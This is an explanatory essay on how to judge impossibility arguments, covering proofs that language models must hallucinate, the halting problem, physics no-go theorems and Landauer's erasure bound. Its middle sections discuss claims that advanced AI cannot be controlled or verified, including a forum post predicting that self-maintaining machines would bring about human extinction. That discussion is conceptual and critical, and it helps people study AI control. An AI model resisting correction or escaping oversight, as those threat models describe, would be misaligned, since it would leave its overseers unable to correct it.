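# How to judge impossibility arguments about AI error and alignment

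## What an impossibility argument says and what it is made of

An impossibility argument is meant to show that no system of a stated kind can meet a stated requirement. Mathematics and physics have long had such arguments. For example, no ruler-and-compass method trisects every angle, and no engine running in a cycle turns heat entirely into work. Many have recently been made about artificial intelligence. Some conclude that language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, must state falsehoods. Others concern alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. They conclude that nobody can verify that a system is aligned, or that a capable agent cannot also accept correction. If these arguments hold, some researchers are looking for something that does not exist. It therefore matters what each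 argument establishes, which the headline often states less precisely than the proof.

One impossibility claim is that language models will always hallucinate, that is, present false statements as true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) gives a statistical account of where such errors come from. The Decoder's report on the paper, *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, said that language models "will always hallucinate". OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because a model can abstain by answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Whether the report and the summary contradict each other depends on what "always" means.

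A claim that error is inevitable may mean that every model gets some input wrong. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defends a claim of this sort, which would be true even if a model erred only once in a billion questions. One version is easy to establish, because most language models give every possible string of text some probability, however tiny, so each has some chance of producing a falsehood. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes this observation and sets it aside, because errors that rare would hardly matter.

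Kalai and Vempala instead prove a lower bound on the error rate. It applies to calibrated models, meaning roughly that the probabilities they give to statements match how often such statements occur in their training text. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding even from this that hallucinations are inevitable, since later training can reduce them while making the model less calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, distinguish a positive lower bound on the error rate, which implies that errors exist, from a proof that errors exist, which doesn't establish a rate.

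Most people who ask the question want to know whether models will keep making errors often enough to matter. That depends on the use, and no theorem settles it alone. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model answered wrongly 75% of the time and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%. The older model got slightly more answers right (24% against 22%), while the newer one abstained far more often (52% against 1%). A proof that both models must fail somewhere has no bearing on the difference in their error rates.

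### The parts of the argument

Xu and colleagues make a convenient specimen because all the parts of their argument lie in the open.

- **Requirement.** The language model must give the correct output on every input.
- **Class of systems ruled out.** The theorem covers every language model that a computer can run and that learns only from examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. Xu and colleagues grant that it does not apply to a model that also draws on an outside database.
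- **Model.** The theorem is about simplified, precisely defined objects, here a "formal world" in which each input has exactly one correct output, fixed by a function called the ground truth.
- **Proof.** The diagonal argument, worked through below, produces a ground truth that the language model gets wrong.
- **Bridging assumptions.** These are the premises, often unstated, that carry the result from the formal objects to real systems. Xu and colleagues do state one: "the formal world is a part of the real world".

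The conclusion about chatbots depends heavily on that last premise. The proof constructs a ground truth that a given language model gets wrong, but it doesn't show that anyone will ever ask a chatbot to compute such a function. A reader can therefore accept the mathematics and still doubt the conclusion.

Physicists use the term "no-go theorem", which *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines as an argument that a set of assumptions is incompatible with a theory's predictions, so that at least one assumption must be given up. John Bell's theorem of 1964 is the standard example. It limits how strongly measurements on two distant particles can agree if each result has only local causes, and quantum theory predicts stronger agreement. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2015) argues that Bell's result and others like it are constraints, not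 no-go theorems in themselves, and that a constraint alone does not establish a prohibition. Cuffaro holds that some of these theorems are striking when the question is what nature is like, but have no force when the question is which classical devices people could build to reproduce quantum statistics. The mathematics is the same in both settings, but the premise connecting it to the question is different.

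The assumptions inside the proof also need checking, because a conclusion deduced from questionable assumptions is itself in doubt. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) calls this point "rather trivial", but checking the assumptions usually takes most of the effort.

### The order of "for every" and "there is"

Suppose that a checker is a program that reads another program and answers whether it will ever finish. Here are two claims about checkers that sound alike:

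- No checker works for every program. (For every checker there is a program on which it fails.)
- For some program no checker works. (There is a program on which every checker fails.)

No checker can correctly tell whether every program finishes, as the proof below shows, but no single program defeats all checkers. Any given program either finishes or does not. If one checker answers "finishes" for every program and another always answers "never finishes", one of them is right about the given program, though neither is useful. The program that causes the failure changes with the checker, so the theorem does not rule out that somebody can establish what one particular program does.

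The same switch separates two results about hallucination. In Xu and colleagues' most general theorem, for every language model there is a ground truth that it gets wrong, and they add in a footnote that this ground truth differs from one model to the next. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order and proves that there is a single ground truth that every language model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. This result is stronger, but its ground truth cannot be computable, because any program that always gave acceptable answers would count as a language model under the paper's definition and so contradict the theorem. The ground truth in Xu and colleagues' theorem is computable, so some other program gets all of it right.

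### Kinds of impossibility

Impossibility arguments differ in the obstacle they rest on. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the theorems that bear on AI and sorted them by mechanism into five categories: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. The table matches these categories approximately with those of a more common division.

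| Kind | Example | Nearest heading in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | No program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will finish. | Deduction |
| Computational hardness | No fast method decides, for every list of integers, whether some of them add up to a given total (unless a widely held conjecture is false). | Intractability |
| Statistical lower bound | If 20% of birthdays occur just once in the training text, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. | Induction |
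| Incompatible axioms | No account in which all causes are local yields every correlation that quantum theory predicts. | Tradeoffs |
| Physical resource bound | Erasing a random bit releases at least a minimum amount of heat (Landauer's bound). | None |

The right-hand column omits indistinguishability, which covers cases where two situations call for different responses but look the same to the system. This category overlaps with the others. Kalai and Vempala's bound, for example, could belong under it as easily as under induction. Das and Srivastava state the bound's assumption that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model cannot tell an unseen fact from an invention. Some real facts, such as birthdays, have so little pattern that they come close to meeting the assumption, while arithmetic is far from meeting it.

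Brcic and Yampolskiy also found that some of the theorems they collected are too specific or carry implicit assumptions that limit their application. Yampolskiy has argued for years that advanced AI cannot be controlled, so this criticism does not come from hostility to impossibility results.

### The diagonal argument and the halting problem

Georg Cantor published the diagonal argument in 1891 to show that some infinite collections are too large to list. The argument can be shown in a small table that records whether each of three machines halts (finishes) or loops (runs forever) on the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

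| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **halts** | loops | loops |
| Machine 2 | halts | **loops** | halts |
| Machine 3 | loops | halts | **halts** |

The entries on the diagonal are halts, loops, halts. Reversing each one gives loops, halts, loops. A machine D that behaves this way differs from machine 1 on input 1, from machine 2 on input 2 and from machine 3 on input 3. D is therefore a fourth machine, and there is nothing odd about that yet.

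It becomes odd when the table holds every program there is. Such a table exists in principle, because a program is a finite string of symbols and one can list all the strings by length and then alphabetically. The reversed diagonal still differs from every row, so no program behaves like D. But suppose that somebody had a checker that could fill in any cell correctly. Then D would be easy to write:

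1. Take a number *n*.
2. Ask the checker whether program *n* halts on input *n*.
3. If the answer is "halts", loop forever. If the answer is "loops", halt.

D is itself a program, so it also has a row in the table, say row *d*. When D runs on the input *d*, it loops if the checker answers "halts" and halts if the checker answers "loops", so the checker is wrong either way. If the checker never answers, D waits forever, and the checker has still failed. The rest of D is a line or two of ordinary code, so the checker is the part that cannot exist. It was meant to solve the halting problem, which computer scientists call undecidable because no program solves every instance of it. The proof also shows how to take any proposed checker and construct a program on which it fails.

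In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing used this kind of reasoning to show that no mechanical method can decide which statements of logic are provable. David Hilbert had asked for such a method, a problem known as the Entscheidungsproblem. The name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s. Rice's theorem later extended the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. Xu and colleagues use the same table with language models as rows and prompts as columns, and define the correct answer to each prompt to differ from the diagonal entry.

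Applying the halting proof to real computers requires the bridging assumption that they have unlimited memory, which is false. A machine with finite memory has finitely many configurations, so it must eventually halt or repeat one, and in principle a checker could wait to see which. But Marvin Minsky calculated that a computer with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number about three hundred thousand digits long, so the wait could be far too long for this method to be usable. Even after finding a false premise, then, one still has to ask how much its being false changes what can be done with the real system.

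### Worst case and typical case

The diagonal argument shows that every checker fails on at least one possible input. This is a worst-case result, and it can differ greatly from the typical case, which is how often a checker fails on the inputs that actually occur.

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) shows that a quick test can settle whether nearly all programs halt on one kind of Turing machine, a simple idealised computer whose head moves left and right along a tape with a left-hand end. The test is to run a program for *n* steps, where *n* is its number of internal states, and watch what happens. As *n* grows, the share of programs the test can settle tends to 100%. When *n* is large, a randomly chosen program keeps entering states it has not been in before, so each move of its head is like a coin toss. A random walk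 of this kind returns to the end of the tape with probability one, and there the head falls off and the computation stops.

Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that this result has limits. The proof does not work for machines whose tape is infinite in both directions. For those machines, their simplest test settles only the programs that contain no instruction to halt, which are about 13.5% of the total. They also point out that if one counted every string of C++ code, including those that don't compile, almost all programs would be trivial. Whether a result holds for "almost all" programs therefore depends on how one counts them, and nobody writes programs by drawing them at random. Tools that work on code people wrote give better evidence about typical cases. The T2 prover, for instance, can show that certain Windows driver routines always finish.

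Saying that a model fails on infinitely many inputs can also mislead, because those inputs may be rare. A language model that fails on every prompt longer than a billion characters fails on infinitely many prompts, but its users may never enter one. Suzuki and colleagues point out that an infinite set of inputs can have an arbitrarily small total probability. They also prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can get arbitrarily close to zero, even though the model still hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

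The worst case still matters because an attacker looks for the inputs on which a system fails and uses them, even if they would otherwise be rare. Brcic and Yampolskiy's conclusion that the deductive theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security fits this setting. The theorems leave open how close to 100% one can get.

### Conditional results

Some impossibility theorems hold only if an unproved conjecture, usually P ≠ NP, is true. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check that quickly when given a solution. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

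Xu and colleagues state which of their results depend on an unproven assumption. They list tasks on which any language model must fail if its running time grows only as a power of the input's length, which they think includes all existing ones. Writing out every string of *n* characters over a two-letter alphabet is on the list with no extra assumption, because there are 2^*n* such strings and printing them takes too long. Deciding whether some of *n* given integers add up to a target is on the list only if P ≠ NP. If someone found a fast method for that problem, the theorem would still be true as an if-then statement, but it would no longer show that language models must fail at the task.

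A developer can measure calibration and decide to give it up, but can't decide whether an assumption like P ≠ NP is true. Even if that conjecture is true, it guarantees only that every fast method fails on some lists of integers. It doesn't rule out a fast method that handles nearly all the lists people actually have.

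## Three views of what an impossibility argument should change

Researchers who agree that an impossibility theorem about AI is valid can still disagree about what to do next. Three responses have serious defenders. The first is to abandon the aim that the theorem rules out. The second is to look for a premise to give up. The third is to find out how closely the theorem's model resembles any real system before changing anything.

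### The view that limits bind

People who think impossibility arguments set real limits suspect that some alignment research is pursuing an impossible goal, as inventors did for centuries when they tried to build a machine that would run forever without fuel. Each failure led to a new design, but none could have worked because such a machine would violate the laws of physics. In a 2024 remark that opens *Designing for perpetual control*, Roman Yampolskiy compared the perpetual motion machine with a "perpetual safety device", which would have to guarantee that every new version of a self-modifying system is as safe as the last.

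*The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, a forum post of June 2023, asks how testing one proposal for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) after another differs from what the medieval inventors did. Flying machines and Moon rockets also looked impossible once, and the author allows that the control of AGI could turn out to be solvable. But funders had already bet tens of millions of dollars on research that presupposes a solution. The author suggests hedging that bet with a few million for people who try to show that no solution exists. If they succeeded, everyone else could stop looking. Hossenfelder (2010) observes in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* that physicists value no-go theorems for much the same reason, since the theorems reduce the number of theories that anyone has to consider.

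Another argument places the burden of proof on the people who want to build highly capable AI, rather than on their critics. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not unsolvable before they invest in it, yet he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that anyone could control such an AI. He justifies this burden by the possibility of extinction, where there is "no such thing as partial safety" and people can't learn from a mistake that kills them all. *The Control Problem* concludes that if nobody can give a sound statistical guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below some acceptable percentage, that is reason enough not to build AGI, even without proof that disaster will happen.

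A more moderate version comes from Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, which makes three claims:

- Alignment has no single fixed target, because human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself.
- Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in all the conditions it may encounter.
- Systems that are aligned one by one can still do harm together.

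For the second claim, Großmann cites hardness results on verifying, monitoring and filtering AI systems. Großmann grants that these are worst-case results, but argues that the worst case is the right one to study because a general guarantee has to cover rare cases too. Rare failures also add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. For the third claim, Großmann cites an experiment with models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor others like it established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

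People who agree that alignment has a fundamental limit can still disagree about policy. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified alignment problems have solutions and that alignment research is worth doing, but rejects the hope of solving alignment once and for all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, campaigns to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment. Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something that can be finished, and would rather spend money now on limiting harm and making institutions more resilient. *The Control Problem* concludes that nobody should build AGI at all.

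An impossibility claim covers every method anyone will ever think of, and a single counterexample refutes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, made this point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, and Yampolskiy agrees that people should study a problem in detail before declaring it unsolvable. In quantum physics, a counterexample to one impossibility proof appeared twenty years after the proof.

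### The view that limits locate an assumption

Quantum mechanics usually gives only probabilities for the result of a single measurement. Einstein thought this suggested that the theory left something out. Further facts about each particle, known as hidden variables, might settle the result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists thought ruled out hidden variables.

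The proof relies on an assumption about averages. In quantum mechanics, the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when no experiment can measure both quantities at once. Von Neumann required this additivity of the hypothetical hidden-variable states as well. In such a state, repeated measurements of a quantity always give the same result, so the average is simply that result. The results themselves must then add up, and Bell (1982), in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, shows with a short calculation that they can't. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1/2 or −1/2 in the usual units. Quantum theory represents the spin along a diagonal as the sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions, divided by √2. Additivity would therefore require

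±1/2 = (±1/2 ± 1/2)/√2.

The right-hand side is either 0 or about ±0.71, so the equation never holds. Given the assumption, hidden variables are impossible.

The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption", but her objection attracted little attention. Mermin and Schack (2018) explain her reasoning in *Homer nodded*. Additivity holds for the groups of particles that ordinary quantum states describe, but nothing shows that it also holds for a smaller group picked out by some new feature. To assume that it does is to assume that no such feature makes a difference, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

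In 1952 David Bohm produced a working theory with hidden variables, building on Louis de Broglie's 1927 idea. In Bohm's theory every particle has a definite position at all times, and a wave guides its motion. If the starting positions follow the probabilities that quantum mechanics assigns, the later positions do too, and the theory's predictions match those of ordinary quantum mechanics (leaving relativity aside). During a spin measurement, a magnet splits the wave into parts that move away from each other, and the particle ends up in one part or another depending on where it started. The result therefore depends on both the particle and the magnet. Measuring spin along the diagonal means turning the magnet, which makes it a different experiment, so its result need not be the sum of what two other experiments would have given.

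Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, identified the same gap as Hermann, apparently without knowing her work. Hidden-variable states have to reproduce the quantum averages only when averaged together, so each state need not obey the rule for averages. Bell also gave a much simpler counterexample than Bohm's, in which one extra number between −1/2 and 1/2 fixes the result of every spin measurement on a single particle. As a student, Bell had read an admiring account of the proof, put the question aside and, as he later wrote, "got on with more practical things".

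Bell's 1982 paper ends with the hope that de Broglie will inspire people who suspect that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination". Just before this remark, which people often quote as a verdict on all impossibility proofs, Bell exempts the proofs about local causality, including that of his own 1964 theorem. Bohm's theory is not a counterexample to those proofs, because in it distant particles influence one another.

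*Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks 2018) disputes this account of von Neumann's mistake, arguing that he never claimed to exclude all hidden variables, only those that keep quantum theory's way of representing physical quantities. Mermin and Schack answer that one can keep that representation and give up additivity for the hidden-variable states alone. *Hidden Variables* (2024) also defends von Neumann. On either reading, though, the proof does not rule out a theory like Bohm's, and the physicists who thought it settled the question were wrong.

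Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, uses this history to introduce a general account. A no-go theorem shows that a goal contradicts a combination of physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, the framework of the proof and sometimes well-established background facts. Logic alone doesn't determine which of these to give up, the goal included. Scientists tend to drop the goal because nobody has achieved it yet.

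Dardashti's main example is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published in 1967. Physicists had hoped to unify the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, which relate different kinds of particle. The theorem showed that the two could be combined only trivially, with each remaining independent of the other, and it ended most of this work. Within a few years three groups found a nontrivial combination, now called supersymmetry. They were pursuing other aims, and their first papers didn't mention the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that the symmetries are described by a mathematical structure called a Lie algebra, and the three groups used a more general structure.

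Dardashti therefore suggests initially reading no-go theorems as "go theorems" that list places to look for a way through. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) defends a similar reading of a theorem in quantum field theory. There may be no way through, and Dardashti says the case for real impossibility gets stronger if every replacement for an assumption runs into a new theorem or an unacceptable consequence.

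### The view that limits need measurement

An engineer who hears of a limit will probably ask how far away it is. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, took this approach in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (*Nature*, 2014). He reviewed limits on manufacturing, energy, physical space, design effort and algorithms, and described how engineers had got around some of them. He also distinguished tight limits, which are close to what people can achieve, from loose ones, which are too distant to matter much in practice. For example, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, which is too high a limit to affect chip design.

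Chipmakers did run into another limit. They print circuits with light, and diffraction restricts how fine a pattern one exposure can produce. With the ultraviolet light the industry used for many years, the narrowest lines in a dense pattern were about 36 nanometres wide. Manufacturers printed finer patterns by exposing the same layer more than once, since the limit applied only to each exposure. Landauer's bound is limited in scope too. It applies to erasing information, so it does not cover reversible computing, which erases nothing.

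People on AI forums have made a related reply to the comparison with perpetual motion. A physicist can reject a design without finding its flaw because the laws of thermodynamics have survived well over a century of tests on all sorts of engines and materials. No theorem about alignment has a record like that, and even a rigorous proof doesn't establish its own bridging assumptions. Some of them add that the complexity that keeps anyone from proving a large neural network safe also makes it hard to prove that no such network could be safe. Even without a theorem, the comparison has a more modest use as a warning that a plan's length and complexity may obscure the step that doesn't work.

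*The Control Problem* is a good test for this view. It credits its technical reasoning to Forrest Landry, a systems theorist. The post argues that machines that maintain and replace their own parts need conditions that would kill us, such as the heat of over 1,400 °C needed to melt silicon. It says that the parts that help create such conditions will spread over time, and that no control system can correct all their effects. The post concludes that human extinction follows with certainty, but it leaves out the formal reasoning. One reader commented that this is a plausible scenario but not a logical necessity, since the machines could use the rest of the solar system or live in some kind of symbiosis with biological life.

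According to the post, the question is whether the control we can have exceeds the control we need. The limits it lists suggest that control will always be incomplete, but they don't establish how much we can have or how much we need. One of them is the good regulator theorem, which says roughly that the simplest optimal controller must contain a model of whatever it controls. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that a controller can be good enough without being optimal. In their survey, they mark Yampolskiy's own result, the uncontrollability of AI, as proved "under degenerate conditions".

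Measurement can also make a limit more credible. Markov suggested that when a new technology keeps running into engineering difficulties, the cause may be an undiscovered limit. Someone who holds this view could conclude that alignment is impossible, but their evidence would have to include the results of actual attempts to align AI.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether a proof covers every route to the goal. *The Control Problem* tries to cover them all by arguing that any method of control has to be a feedback loop, which detects what is happening, models it, simulates the effects, compares them with a standard and corrects them. A limit on any of these steps would then affect every method. Großmann instead examines verification, monitoring and training separately and finds gaps in each. A reader looking for an assumption to drop will notice that this doesn't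 show that a combination of methods must have a gap. Großmann does discuss one combination, Guaranteed Safe AI, which joins a model of the world to a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann objects that its guarantees depend on an accurate model of the world, which is hard to ensure in an open environment.

An impossibility theorem's model may not fit the system people care about. Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would also cover the easier cases. But if control is impossible in the hardest case, it may still be possible in others. Yampolskiy says, for example, that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. He leaves the average case to future work, and expects advancing technology to eventually force us to face the hardest one.

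The size of the failure that a theorem proves unavoidable matters just as much. Großmann's point about scale is correct, but applying it requires a failure rate. If a system failed only once in a trillion uses, a billion uses would probably produce no failures. As with hallucination, a proof that failures exist doesn't establish how often they happen. People can measure the rate of ordinary errors, but they can't wait for data on an error that would end in extinction, and the argument about the burden of proof is most persuasive in that case.

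Knowing that an assumption can be given up isn't enough, because we may lose a lot or very little by giving it up. Dropping additivity for hidden-variable states meant losing no successful predictions, though Bohm's theory includes influences between distant particles, which many physicists dislike. With corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its operators correct it, giving up an assumption may mean losing a property that the designers wanted.

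The remaining question is how secure the premises are, which is hard to judge from the proof alone. Coleman and Mandula openly described one of theirs as "both technical and ugly" and hoped that someone would weaken it. They defended another by saying that most physicists believed it. But they did not list the assumption that supersymmetry did without.

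## How the minimum energy of computing moved from every step to erasure

Computers turn electricity into heat, and physics sets a minimum amount of heat only for the steps of a calculation that destroy information. A computer can avoid almost all of those steps. In the 1940s and 1950s, several scientists believed that the minimum applied to every step. Their arguments, too, relied on an unstated premise, that the ways of computing these scientists had examined were the only ones.

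### A price on every step

In 1949 John von Neumann, whose proof about hidden variables had misled so many physicists, lectured on computing machines and brains. Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death and published them in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). According to Burks's summary, von Neumann calculated the least energy that a machine must dissipate, or turn into heat, "per elementary act of information". By this he meant a decision between two alternatives or the transmission of one unit of information. His formula for a choice among *N* alternatives was kT ln *N*, where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperatures into energies) and ln is the natural logarithm. For two alternatives at 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C, this gives

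kT ln 2 ≈ (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) × (300 kelvin) × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Von Neumann knew that real devices used far more energy than this. He estimated that a neuron uses about 10^11 times as much energy per act. His numbers for a vacuum tube, the switch in the computers of the time, come to about 2 × 10^16 times the minimum. He didn't know why the gap was so large, but suspected it had something to do with reliability.

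Burks's summary contains the calculation but no argument that a machine has to lose this energy. Rolf Landauer, the IBM physicist who later corrected the claim, wrote in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) that von Neumann could have answered the question properly, and perhaps did, but that he knew of no published record of it. Most discussion in the 1950s was casual and unpublished. People reasoned that a signal needs an energy of about kT to stand out from the random jiggling that heat causes, and then treated the energy a step uses as energy it wastes, though the two can be very different. In *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982), Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, compares a computer to a car. Drivers usually stop a car with the brakes, which turn its energy of motion into heat, but a flywheel could store that energy for later use.

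The physicist Léon Brillouin attributed the minimum energy to measurement. He was responding to a puzzle that James Clerk Maxwell posed in 1867, in which a tiny being, now known as Maxwell's demon, watches the molecules in a box of gas and opens a door in a partition to let them through in only one direction. The demon could collect all the gas on one side without doing any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a closed system cannot fall. (Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in.) Brillouin replied that the demon has to see the molecules. Seeing one takes a photon with more energy than kT, so that it stands out from the thermal radiation that fills the box. Brillouin assumed that this energy is lost.

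He applied similar reasoning to a machine that reads a punched tape with light, and concluded that more reliable measurements require more energy. A measurement with an error probability of η would require about kT ln(1/η), so an error rate of one in a thousand would require about 7 kT per reading.

Brillouin and Dennis Gabor both tried to defeat the demon with light, and each analysed a different way of making a measurement. Landauer remarks in *Information Is Physical* (1991) that neither asked how anybody knew these were the least wasteful ways. The energy a particular method uses shows only that the minimum is no higher than that. To prove that the minimum is no lower, they would have had to rule out every method that uses less energy, and neither did.

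In his theory of communication, Claude Shannon showed that sending a bit along a certain kind of noisy line takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, assuming that the receiver dissipates the signal's energy. Later authors similarly treated this as a law about all communication, but Landauer points out that bits can also be sent in other ways, such as by mailing a floppy disk.

### Landauer's argument about erasure

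Landauer published his own answer in 1961, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*. The paper starts with a memory that stores one bit as the position of a particle, which sits in one of two valleys separated by a hill. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. Erasing the bit means making the particle end up in a standard position, say the right valley, wherever it started.

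An operator who knows where the particle is can do this with no net use of energy. If the particle is already on the right, the operator leaves it alone. If it is on the left, the operator pushes it up the hill and recovers the same energy as it rolls down the other side. But those are two different procedures, and a computer normally applies the same procedure whatever the data.

Without friction, no single procedure can bring the particle to rest on the right from either valley. Suppose some sequence of pushes did. The laws of frictionless mechanics allow any motion to happen in reverse. In reverse, a particle at rest on the right would have to end up on the left in one case and on the right in the other, despite starting from the same state and receiving the same pushes. This can't happen, because those laws give each starting state exactly one future. So something other than the particle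 must end up in a different state depending on which valley the particle started in.

Landauer then worked out how much heat this involves:

1. A random bit may be in either valley. After the erasure it is in a known one, so the number of physical states it might be in has halved.
2. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, so the bit's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
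3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
4. If the surroundings take up this entropy as heat at temperature T, they receive at least kT ln 2.

The same reasoning applies to any operation that merges states, so that the input can't always be recovered from the output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so three of the four possible input pairs give 0. With random inputs, two bits of information go in and about 0.81 of a bit comes out. The minimum heat is therefore about 1.19 × kT ln 2, or 0.82 kT. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1 without merging states, so the argument sets no minimum for it.

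Landauer's argument was better than Brillouin's because it counts states instead of analysing a particular device. It therefore applies to any device that erases information, provided that the second law of thermodynamics holds for that device. The philosopher John Norton disputes the reasoning, though laboratory measurements agree with the bound. Landauer noted that the argument doesn't guarantee that any device can reach the minimum. It also sets no minimum for computations that erase nothing.

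### Why a useful computer seemed to need erasure

To get from a minimum energy for erasing to a minimum for computing, Landauer needed a second premise, that useful computers have to erase. He presented this as a belief and gave several reasons for it. One was that existing machines erased all the time. Another was that logically reversible gates, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs, can't build every logical function if they have only one or two inputs.

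Landauer described a gate with three inputs that can compute AND reversibly. It leaves the bits *p* and *q* as they are and flips the third bit, *r*, if *p* and *q* are both 1. If *r* starts at 0, it ends up as *p* AND *q*. Applying the gate a second time restores the original values, so no information is lost. Landauer therefore knew in 1961 that a machine could make an irreversible operation reversible by keeping its inputs.

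Landauer objected that every AND needs a fresh 0 to write on, and that every step leaves behind information the program may never use again. A program that runs forever would eventually fill any memory. For a program that stops, the machine would need enough zeros at the start, so somebody would have to know in advance how often each operation would occur. Setting those bits to 0 is itself erasure. Landauer concluded that such a machine would save heat while running the program only by producing a comparable amount while loading it. He did not regard it as a useful computer in the normal sense.

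So a machine could either keep its records until they filled its memory or use energy to erase them. Landauer had argued this carefully, and had considered the most obvious way around it before rejecting it. In his 1994 retrospect, he blamed his mistake on having assumed, "quite incorrectly", that a machine made of reversible steps was a kind of look-up table, whose designer would have to foresee every possible course of the computation.

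### Bennett's way out

In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Bennett showed that a computer has a third option for its records, which is to clear them by running the calculation backwards. Landauer's paper had hinted at why this might work. He had observed that resetting bits produces less heat if one tailors the operation to what one knows about them. The record of a calculation is far from random, since the machine that produced it can recompute exactly what it contains.

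Running the computation backwards would also destroy the answer, so the machine first copies the answer onto a blank register. This copying merges no states, because one can still recover the earlier state from the later one.

Take the sum (2 + 3) × 4. The machine keeps the three inputs throughout and has three further registers, all starting at 0.

| Step | Sum | Product | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
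| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Add 2 + 3 to the sum register | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Add sum × 4 to the product register | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 3. Add the product to the answer register | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4. Subtract sum × 4 from the product register | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 5. Subtract 2 + 3 from the sum register | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Steps 1 and 2 do the calculation and leave a record. Step 3 copies the result, and steps 4 and 5 undo the first two in reverse order. At the end the machine holds the inputs, the answer and two blank registers.

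Step 5 leaves the sum register at 0, as erasure would, but it keeps different starting values distinct. An ordinary reset turns the register to 0 whatever it holds, merging many states into one, whereas subtracting 2 + 3 gives 0 only if the register holds 5. If it had held 6, it would now hold 1, so one could still tell the two cases apart.

This also answers Landauer's worry about supplying fresh zeros. The machine returns its scratch registers to 0 when it finishes, so the next program can reuse them. Somebody has to prepare them only once, not for every calculation.

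Bennett used a Turing machine with three tapes to prove that the method works for any program. The first tape is for working, the second records which rule the machine applied at each step, and the third receives the answer. If the ordinary machine takes *n* steps and its answer is *l* symbols long, the reversible one takes 4*n* + 4*l* + 5 steps and needs *n* + 1 squares of tape for the record. Bennett describes the time as roughly doubled, but the formula has a factor of 4 because the construction also splits each ordinary step into two simpler ones. A million-step calculation with a ten-symbol answer would take 4,000,045 steps and fill 1,000,001 squares with its record before clearing them.

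For long calculations, the extra memory is a bigger problem than the extra time, but the machine can use less memory by taking longer. It can divide the job into segments and clear the record of each before starting the next, keeping only a snapshot of its working memory at the end of each segment. When the job is done, it clears the snapshots in the same way. If the original program takes *n* steps and uses *s* squares of memory, the temporary storage falls to about 2√(*ns*) squares, while the machine goes through every step twice forwards and twice backwards. For a million steps and 100 squares of memory, dividing the job reduces the temporary storage from a million squares to about 20,000 and roughly doubles the time.

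A general-purpose machine also has to keep its input, since many different inputs can lead to the same answer. If the user later erases the input, Landauer's minimum applies. But, as Landauer noted in 1991, that minimum energy grows with the size of the input and not with the number of steps, which may be vastly larger.

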